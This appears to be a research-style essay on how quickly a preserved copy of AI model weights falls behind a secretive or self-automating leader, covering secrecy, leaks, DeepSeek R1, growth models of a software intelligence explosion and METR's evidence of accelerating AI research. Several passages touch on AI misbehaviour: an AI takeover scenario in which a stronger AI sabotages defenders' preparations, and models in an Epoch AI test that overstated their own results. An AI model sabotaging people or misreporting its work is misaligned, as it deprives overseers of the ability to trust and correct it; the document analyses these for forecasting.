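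People who expect very fast AI progress disagree about whether defenders could survive a lag of even six months. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised an AI takeover scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. Kokotajlo (2025) replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that he fears defenders six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. Davidson answered that six months seems tolerable when physical infrastructure takes years to build.

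In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubted that defenders would use their lead. He pointed out that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. A regime could be just as slow to protect itself against an old copy, which would leave the holder more time. But if the regime also controls the factories and the power supply, it can obstruct the holder's preparations without a smarter model, which makes Davidson's argument about slow construction less reassuring.

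## If the leader stops publishing and releasing

A regime that controls the leading developer also controls what outsiders can learn from it. An unchanged copy of a model's weights falls behind at the same speed whether the leader is open or secretive. But secrecy deprives whoever holds the copy of ways to catch up, and can leave them unable to tell how far behind they are.

### Four things to withhold

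A leader can withhold its research papers, its weights, public access to its models, and knowledge of how capable those models are. Developers already withhold different combinations of these. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it described the architecture down to the number of attention heads, but described the training data only in general terms. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, but outsiders knew roughly how good it was at hacking because AISI had tested it. By contrast, Fortune (2025) reported that Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report.

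| What the leader withholds | What this prevents | What a holder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Copying the leader's methods | Rediscover them, recruit someone who knows them, or learn from the leader's public models |
| Weights | Switching to the newer model, or training on its full probabilities | Distil from its written answers |
| Public access | Distilling from written answers, or testing the model for weaknesses | Apply published methods to the copy |
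| Knowledge of capability | Seeing which research pays off, or measuring the gap | Make estimates from leaks, chip purchases and the leader's actions |

A holder of preserved weights can often work around one of these restrictions, but the four together leave little to draw on except independent research and leaks. Ending public access also stops open-weight developers from training their models on the leader's outputs.

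### The argument for a growing lag

The argument that secrecy would leave everyone else far behind has three premises: followers depend on ideas the leader discloses, the leader can keep its other ideas secret, and followers are slow to discover those ideas themselves. If all three are true, the lag should grow once the leader stops disclosing anything.

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. A follower gets an idea by whichever route is quickest, and then needs time to build a model with it:

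lag = min(*T*ₚ, *T*ₗ, *T*ᵢ) + *B*.

Here *T*ₚ is the time until the leader publishes the idea, *T*ₗ the time until it leaks, *T*ᵢ the time until the follower discovers it independently, and *B* the building time. In an invented example, publication takes 6 months, independent discovery 9, a leak 12 and building 3. If the leader stops publishing, the lag rises from 9 months to 12 and stays there.

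The lag keeps growing only if followers also progress more slowly than the leader. If they advance at a fraction *f* of the leader's pace, their lag grows by 1 − *f* months every month. At 80% of the leader's pace, they would fall a further 2.4 months behind each year. The leader therefore has to produce new secrets faster than followers can find or replace them, not just keep a few methods secret.

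### How DeepSeek matched o1

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is the best-known test of these premises. OpenAI announced it in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview. The company disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use long chains of thought, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It also published scores and a few examples of the model's reasoning, but not the algorithm, the training problems or the model's size.

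OpenAI chose to show users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean stopping other developers from training on the full reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after o1-preview, with its weights and a detailed account of the method. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company began with the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and had it write 16 answers to each problem. A program rewarded correct answers in the required format. For each answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, the training procedure then calculated

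*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation),

and made answers with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and the others less likely. For example, if four of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 problems each, and the model generated about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although DeepSeek had not yet shown it worked examples of long reasoning. Its answers became much longer during training, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and more training to produce R1.

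| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (% correct) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

Each company ran its own tests, so small differences in scores mean little. Still, R1 was clearly in the same class as o1, and DeepSeek reached that level without a paper explaining how o1 worked. This is good evidence that followers don't need the leader's full method, and that they can sometimes work out a missing part within months.

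But OpenAI had said publicly that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, which is valuable information for a company deciding how to use its computing power. DeepSeek could also draw on years of published research. Its reinforcement learning algorithm was a simpler alternative to one that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. The web pages in V3's training data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, though DeepSeek says it did not add such answers deliberately.

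R1 may also have caught up unusually quickly. OpenAI announced its next major reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the first open-weight model to score higher than o3 was Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. A version of Qwen3 came within 1.5 points of o3 in July 2025, so if a near match counts, the lag was only about three months from o3's release.

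Judging secrecy by cases like R1 also probably makes independent discovery look easier than it is, because outsiders can't count the methods that a leader never mentioned and nobody else discovered.

A newer example has a similar weakness. Microsoft AI (2026) built its MAI-Thinking-1 model without distillation, on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited", and found it competitive with models of similar size. But DeepSeek's method had been public for 17 months by then. The result suggests that a rich company can do without a teacher model, but not that it can quickly find a method everyone else has kept secret.

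### How long secrets last

Mansfield (1985) used data from 100 American firms to estimate how quickly industrial secrets reached competitors. On average, rivals learned of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

A secret that lasts a year would do little to keep a regime in power for decades, but a year is three times the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026. At the recent rate of progress, if followers had to wait a year for each of the leader's methods to leak and then needed a few months to use it, they would be more than 14 ECI points behind.

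AI methods may leak faster than the industrial processes of the 1980s. A researcher can remember the idea behind DeepSeek's reward calculation without taking any files. Researchers also change employers often. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 marks at least three contributors as having left the team.

Files also leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted them online. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

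But Mansfield's firms sold many of their inventions, so rivals could buy them and take them apart. A model that only a few people inside one building can use gives rivals much less to study. Some knowledge is also hard to carry away, such as thousands of training environments or the experience of keeping a very large training run stable.

A method can also leak to a rival without reaching everyone else. A large company can offer a departing researcher a salary, a team and a data centre to put the knowledge to use. A group looking after one preserved copy can offer none of these, and may hear of the method only if the rival publishes it. For that group, *T*ₗ could be much longer than Mansfield's averages, even if the leader's competitors are well informed.

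### What the leading developers disclose now

The leading developers have published less about their best models since 2023. In March of that year, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety.

Google DeepMind has restricted publication too. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the company had made its vetting of papers stricter. The report was based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the same report, the changes include a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Berkowitz notes DeepMind's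 reply that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, but that number doesn't show how many of its important ideas it publishes.

If followers can find an idea by themselves in less than six months, a six-month embargo on it would add less than six months to the lag. DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days, so a six-month embargo would not have protected OpenAI for long. Permanent secrecy about ideas that are harder to rediscover would matter more.

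The best recent evidence that developers still have valuable secrets comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may be wrong about the value of particular details, but it evidently believes that its rivals don't already have them.

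Companies known for open weights have also kept the weights of some models private. Meta, which released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own interface. Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max in 2025 while continuing to release the weights of other Qwen models.

Disclosure has increased in one area, the leaders' pace of progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

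OpenAI went further in November by publishing its pretraining losses. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz then called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish theirs, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Kaplan called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution of a kind that "labs rarely share".

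These figures help outsiders estimate the capability gap, but they don't explain how to close it. The fullest accounts of training methods have come from developers that were behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft. That weakens the premise that followers depend on the leader, because they also learn from each other. A leader that stops publishing can't prevent this unless it has some power over the other developers.

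### Models that outsiders never see

A developer has a finished model before the public does. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparation before it released GPT-4, and almost four months passed between the announcement and release of o3. The interval is harder to establish for more recent models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), since updated, lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that their developers appear to have used internally before release, but the list doesn't show for how long.

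Some models may never be released. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report referred to two internal models in August 2026. OpenAI's loss data also include an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the internal model separately and left it out of their trend.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to keep more of their best systems to themselves. A model that can do the work of AI researchers could help its owner pull further ahead, which would make selling access to competitors less attractive. They also acknowledge a large information gap about how companies use their internal models.

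In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it private because of its cost and the risk that others would distill it, and use it to train the cheaper models they sell. In that case, a holder who distilled from the public models would be learning from the private model only indirectly.

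Companies face commercial pressure not to keep everything private, because a company that sells nothing has to fund its next model some other way. This pressure is weaker for a state, which has less need of customers.

### Measuring against an unseen frontier

If the best models are private, a comparison with public ones makes a preserved copy look better than it is. Let *C* be the copy's ability, *P*(*t*) the public frontier and *F*(*t*) the true frontier. Then

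*F*(*t*) − *C* = [*P*(*t*) − *C*] + [*F*(*t*) − *P*(*t*)].

The holder can measure the first bracket but not the second, which is the leader's hidden advantage. If the leader's internal models are six months ahead of the public ones, then at 14 ECI points a year they are about 7 points ahead. A copy of GPT-5 was 12.5 points behind the best released model at the end of August 2026, so it would have been about 19.5 points behind the best internal one.

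The error becomes much larger if releases stop altogether. Suppose nobody else improves on the last public model and the leader continues at the same pace. After two years, the copy of GPT-5 would still appear to be 12.5 points behind, but the true gap would be 47.5 points. Whoever holds the copy might then attempt something against the leader that looks risky but is actually hopeless.

With a hidden advantage of six months, Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models would really be closer to ten.

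A holder can look for indirect evidence of the leader's progress, such as its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Data centres are hard to hide, and their size limits how much training the leader can do. But counting chips doesn't measure the gains from better algorithms.

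The leader can also mislead people about its models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. A regime might exaggerate its models' abilities to discourage opponents, or understate them so that opponents take risks. A holder who can't test the opponent's model should plan for a range of gaps and favor plans that work even if the gap is large.

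A stolen or otherwise obtained copy of an unreleased model would start closer to the true frontier than any public model, but its holder might have to discover what it could do without published scores or instructions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that it may be especially hard to assess the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models and the danger if somebody stole them.

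### When the leader is a state

The measured lags come from companies that compete for staff, publish at least some of their work and sell to customers in many countries. A state could change all of this by classifying research, stopping AI researchers from emigrating and limiting its best models to trusted officials. Stix and colleagues mention that governments may absorb AI companies or take partial control of them, but do not discuss the consequences.

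Stopping emigration would mainly lengthen *T*ₗ, the time before an idea leaks. It wouldn't stop researchers abroad from making the same discovery. To lengthen *T*ᵢ, the state would have to obstruct foreign research as well, for example by cutting off the supply of chips, threatening laboratories or persuading other governments to ban large training runs. A shortage of chips would also lengthen *B*, because followers would need more time to build a model once they had the idea.

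Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and tested its own bomb in August 1949. British scientists had worked on the project, but the United States cut off most cooperation in 1946, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. The ideas spread despite state secrecy, but the Soviet Union and Britain were still four and seven years behind, partly because they had to build plants to make plutonium. Advanced chips could be a similar bottleneck in AI.

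Strict secrecy would also create problems for the regime. Much milder restrictions frustrated some DeepMind staff, according to Berkowitz. A state that prevents unhappy researchers from leaving still can't easily make them do their best work. Dividing a project into sealed groups makes leaks less damaging but keeps researchers from learning about other groups' results. And if the regime uses its best models in police stations and ministries across the country, thousands of people will see what the models can do. But a regime that replaced many researchers and officials with AI would have fewer people who could leak or defect.

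The outcome depends heavily on whether capable developers survive outside the state's control. If they do, they can build on everything already published and on each other's new work. Their lag behind the leader would probably rise well above four months, perhaps to more than a year, but it would not necessarily keep growing. The holder could eventually replace the copy with one of these developers' models.

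If the state shuts down serious AI research everywhere else, *f* drops to zero and every outside model falls a month further behind each month, just as an unchanged copy does. The copy might then be the best model available to anyone opposing the regime, however far behind it is. A holder preparing for this outcome should store published papers, training code and other open-weight models along with the copy, while they are still easy to download.

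## If the leader automates its own research

A regime that keeps its research secret could also have its own models do that research. Each improvement in the models would then add to the effort behind the next one. The frontier might pull away from a preserved copy faster each year, or it might jump ahead once and then slow down. Which happens depends on whether the number of automated researchers grows faster than good ideas become harder to find.

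### The growth model

Economists who study innovation describe the progress of software with the equation

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *c* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*).

*A* is the level of the leader's software, including its training methods. It works like the efficiency factor in effective compute, so doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The left side is the growth rate of *A*. *R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall speed.

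The exponent *λ* measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent *β* measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If *β* is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast for the same effort.

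While people do the research, the growth rate stays constant only if effort keeps rising to make up for the harder problems. The two effects cancel when

*λ*/*β* = (growth rate of *A*)/(growth rate of *R*),

which gives researchers a way to estimate the ratio from past data. If research effort doubled every 12 months and software efficiency every 10, the ratio would be 1.2.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* = *kA* for some constant *k*. The equation becomes

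(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *c* · *k*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

If *λ*/*β* is above 1, the exponent *λ* − *β* is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took three months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 45 months. Real software would reach a physical limit before then, but could improve enormously first. This runaway growth on a fixed stock of chips is called a software intelligence explosion.

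If *λ*/*β* is below 1, growth slows. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.75, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last. The table shows how much the software would have improved since the day of automation, again assuming the first doubling takes three months.

| Time since automation | *λ*/*β* = 1.2 | *λ*/*β* = 1 | *λ*/*β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23-fold | 16-fold | 11-fold |
| 2 years | 2,100-fold | 256-fold | 66-fold |
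| 3 years | 12 million-fold | 4,100-fold | 270-fold |

The three cases look so similar in the first year that even someone inside the leader's laboratory would have trouble telling them apart. Even in the slowing case, software still improves about 4-fold in the third year, compared with a recent yearly gain of 3-fold by several estimates. An unchanged copy would therefore fall behind faster than it has recently, for years, whether the ratio is above or below 1.

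### Estimates of the ratio

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from past rates of progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate the size of the effect. They allowed the ratio to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They guessed a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would. At 14 ECI points a year, three years of progress is 42 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and the best released model in August 2026.

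That range extends well below and well above 1, so the estimate can't show which case applies. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, examined estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates for all three fields put substantial probability above 1, but Ho and Whitfill thought the data too weak and the models too badly specified to support a firm conclusion.

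The ratio depends heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to improve. If research effort and efficiency both double every year, the ratio is 1. If efficiency triples instead, the ratio is 1.6, and if efficiency improves 10-fold, it is 3.3. Published estimates of past efficiency gains cover all of these rates and more. Effort is just as hard to measure, because the number of employees is a poor measure of how much useful research they did. Ho and Whitfill want targeted experiments instead of more arguments over the same figures. For example, a company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover.

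The estimates may also be too high because some methods work better in larger training runs. In the comments on Eth and Davidson's paper, Besiroglu objected that software progress has tracked the growth of hardware. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in a run 100,000 times as large. A company that discovers the method and then buys far more chips will credit its researchers with the 4-fold gain. During a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips hardly changes, so the gain would be closer to 1.1-fold.

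Davidson thinks the correction is small if companies compare methods every few months, but even a small correction matters when the ratio is close to 1. In Davidson's earlier example, a yearly gain shrinks from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. The same proportional reduction would turn a ratio of 1.2 into 0.9.

### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers need chips to test their ideas, and copying the researchers doesn't produce more chips. Whether this stops the feedback depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, researchers short of chips can make up for it with more thought, perhaps by designing smaller or better experiments. If *σ* is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

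Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies. In the notation of the growth model, with *γ* as the weight of computing power in research, progress on a fixed stock of chips speeds up under these conditions:

| Elasticity | Condition |
|---|---|
| *σ* above 1 | *λ* > *β* |
| *σ* equal to 1 | (1 − *γ*)*λ* > *β* |
| *σ* below 1 | *β* < 0 |

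The last condition means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

To estimate *σ*, they collected yearly figures on pay, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. That pattern gives a *σ* of 2.58, so thought and computing power look like good substitutes.

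The result reverses if researchers need experiments close to the size of a frontier model. Frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as operations became cheaper. On this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

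Neither figure is reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong because the assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance.

Eth and Davidson answer the general objection by arguing that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. This helps if experiments stay the same size, but not in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where better algorithms increase the effective size of frontier models and of experiments by the same proportion. Their argument therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small models to predict what will work in large ones.

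### Dividing the work

Progress could also slow because millions of automated researchers are hard to organise. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that automated progress may depend on how well the leader can divide research into parts, coordinate them and recombine the results. He calls the technology for doing this a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion.

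The growth model treats *λ* as a constant, so going from one million researchers to two million helps as much, in proportion, as going from ten to twenty. If useful effort instead stops rising at some maximum *R*ₘ, the growth rate becomes

*c* · *R*ₘ^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*),

which falls as *A* rises. The explosion then ends even if *λ*/*β* was above 1 at the start. The leader might postpone this by using more efficient software to run its AI researchers faster instead of running more of them, which leaves less to coordinate. But a training run that takes three months still takes three months.

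Some tasks may stay beyond AI for a while, and they can hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks that depend on each other, and distinguishes two benefits of better technology. It gives more AI research per chip, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI does its share instantly and people do theirs at the old speed. If people must still do a fraction *h* of the work, research can speed up at most

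1/*h*

times. With 10% of the work left to people, the limit is 10-fold, and doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't change it. Automating half of what remains raises the limit to 20-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists further possible shortages, including data and computing power for training. A regime in the lead can direct more chips to research by serving fewer customers, but it can't easily shorten a long training run or invent data about the world.

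### How much research AI already does

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Each task would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff chose which tasks to give the agents, so AI's share of all research is probably smaller. Most projects also take much longer than a few hours.

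Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set a harder test in October. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully match it.

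Together these results suggest that AI speeds up research mostly by doing the work around an idea. Outsiders can see the same effect in OpenAI's public Codex project, where Epoch AI found that contributors added very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves improve. Companies have asked their staff to estimate this, but METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's survey was weak evidence, because it was small and loosely worded and people are poor at making such estimates. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before full automation.

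METR then spent several months investigating Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its November findings:

- Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.
- AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.
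- METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

The estimate depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models. Data from public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same pace of progress before and after.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an anonymous forum user refitted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.6 times as fast as before also matches the data well. The user prefers the reading that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled. Hiring may also explain part of the speedup. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned new staff, and one called this the biggest factor. METR admits that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

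METR's trend rises about 29 points a year on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. That version differs somewhat from the public index, but if the public index rose at a similar pace, an unchanged copy would fall behind twice as fast as it has since late 2024.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) applies these findings to the three steps of the feedback loop: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than it had seemed, because modest gains in ability produced a great deal more labour, and the second is only somewhat stronger. A doubling of pace without faster growth in computing power contradicts the strictest bottleneck views, but shortages could still appear later. Davidson slightly raised the estimated strength of the third step and considers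 an explosion far from certain, but expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without one.

That last estimate is the most useful for someone planning to keep a copy of the weights. It doesn't require a ratio above 1, and METR's figures suggest that the leading companies are already partway to the conditions it assumes.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss has recently fallen about seven times as fast as before, by the main estimate from Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, which looks like more direct evidence. Other ways of fitting the trend give 4 to 10 times. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

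Loss could also fall suddenly without help from AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI had solved its scaling problems by then, it could have applied two years of accumulated human research and a stock of underused computing power in quick succession. Loss would then fall suddenly even if the research had advanced steadily. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is true, but thinks any rival explanation has to be shown to be better.

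The arithmetic makes this plausible. From GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average. If most of the recent fall was a backlog, that average is a better guide to the underlying pace than the 0.156 a year measured since February 2026. But the average is still nearly three times the rate before 2026, so a backlog may not explain all of the acceleration.

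Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training computation, which OpenAI did not publish, because that would help show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

If the loss is falling because OpenAI is working through a backlog of old ideas and spare chips, the fall should slow in 2027 as the backlog runs out. If automated research is driving the fall, it should continue or speed up that year as the models improve.

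Anthropic's loss curve supports a milder acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article from a Swedish technology site, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the backlog explanation, because a company that never stopped improving its base models had less to catch up on. But the two companies measured loss on different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

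Even more surprisingly, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at the time OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR's index covers skills relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are also getting harder to measure.

In a note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose an explanation. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a finished model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and models differ in how well they use them. Models can write at length on both indices. Reasoning training could therefore have raised the scores from 2024 while loss barely moved, and better base models could have taken over as a source of gains in 2026. The combined gains might look like a steady line. METR presents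 this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual reports.

Faster progress does not necessarily mean that AI is improving itself, because a single new training technique can make progress look faster for a year or two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to the period when developers adopted reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

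### A holder with 1% of the leader's computing power

A preserved copy that can do AI research could, in principle, set off the same feedback for its holder. Suppose that the leader and the holder start on the same day with the same model and the same software, but that the holder has 1% of the leader's chips. At any given level of software the holder can run only 1% as many AI researchers. With *λ* = 0.6, the holder's progress is then

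0.01^0.6 ≈ 0.063

times as fast, so it takes about 16 times as long to reach each new level. This is true in both growth cases. The table compares them after three years, using the same assumptions as before.

| Improvement after three years | *λ*/*β* = 1.2 | *λ*/*β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's software | 12 million-fold | 270-fold |
| Holder's software | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Leader's advantage | 7 million-fold | 160-fold |

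After three years of work, the holder reaches the level the leader had reached after ten weeks. The running lag is then almost 34 months, compared with 36 for someone who did nothing. The growth case determines how far the leader gets in that time but hardly affects the holder's progress.

The difference is less extreme in ECI points. Each doubling of efficiency adds a little under 3 points, according to the relation Ho, Denain and colleagues found between efficiency and ability. Over three years, the holder would gain about 2 points, while the leader would gain about 22 from software alone in the slowing case and about 64 in the explosive case. The leader would probably add chips as well. Nobody has tested the relation over so wide a range, so the 64-point figure is little more than an indication that the gap would be very large.

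The result depends heavily on *λ*. The holder would need 100 times as long as the leader to reach each level if researchers worked perfectly in parallel (*λ* = 1), but only about four times as long if *λ* were 0.3. The obstacles that Trammell describes help the holder because they waste more of the leader's effort. More chips would also help the holder. With 10% of the leader's computing power and *λ* = 0.6, it would take about four times as long as the leader.

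A shortage of experiments could hurt the holder more than the model implies. If the important discoveries appear only in very large training runs, a group with 1% of the chips may never see them. A holder who has only the weights also starts with worse software than the leader, because the weights don't reveal the methods that produced them.

Training a successor from scratch looks even less promising. If the holder's chips can do only 1% of the computation used to train the copy, the new model needs training methods 100 times as efficient to equal the old one. At the pace in the table, that improvement would take decades. The holder could train for longer or distil from the copy, but would usually do better to use the copy to improve its own post-training, its agent software and the software that serves it. Those projects need much less computing power, and each success reduces the amount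 needed for the next.

A holder can also save effort by using other people's discoveries. If published research improves efficiency 3-fold a year, a copy that can read and apply it would give the holder in the example a larger efficiency gain in six months than the holder would discover alone in three years. A copy that can reproduce published work is therefore useful even if it can't yet make discoveries of its own, as long as others keep publishing.

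### The ability a copy would need

The leader benefits from models that can do only part of its research, because its large staff can do the rest. A holder may have no researchers, and a copy that can do 90% of the work is of limited use to someone who can't do the other 10%. How capable a copy must be before it matters as a researcher therefore depends on the people working with it.

The best models of December 2026 are probably already good enough to help a group with a few experienced engineers. The engineers can choose the questions, divide the work into tasks of a few hours and check the results, and a preserved copy of one of these models can complete a useful share of the tasks. This makes a small team more productive, but the engineers' time still limits its progress.

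A group without such people needs a copy that can run a project by itself. The copy has to choose a promising question, design experiments that fit the available chips, recognise mistaken results, and produce a model that does better on tests it wasn't trained for. Epoch AI's October test comes closest to measuring this ability, and models that achieved 15% and 2% of the human gain are far from being able to run a project alone. They also overstated their results, so a holder who can't check the work might replace a good copy with a worse one.

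A sensible threshold would be that a model can achieve most of the gain of a recent human method on several problems it has not seen before, at a cost the holder could afford, and report the results accurately. Once a model meets this threshold, *R* would be roughly proportional to *A*, even for a group of amateurs.

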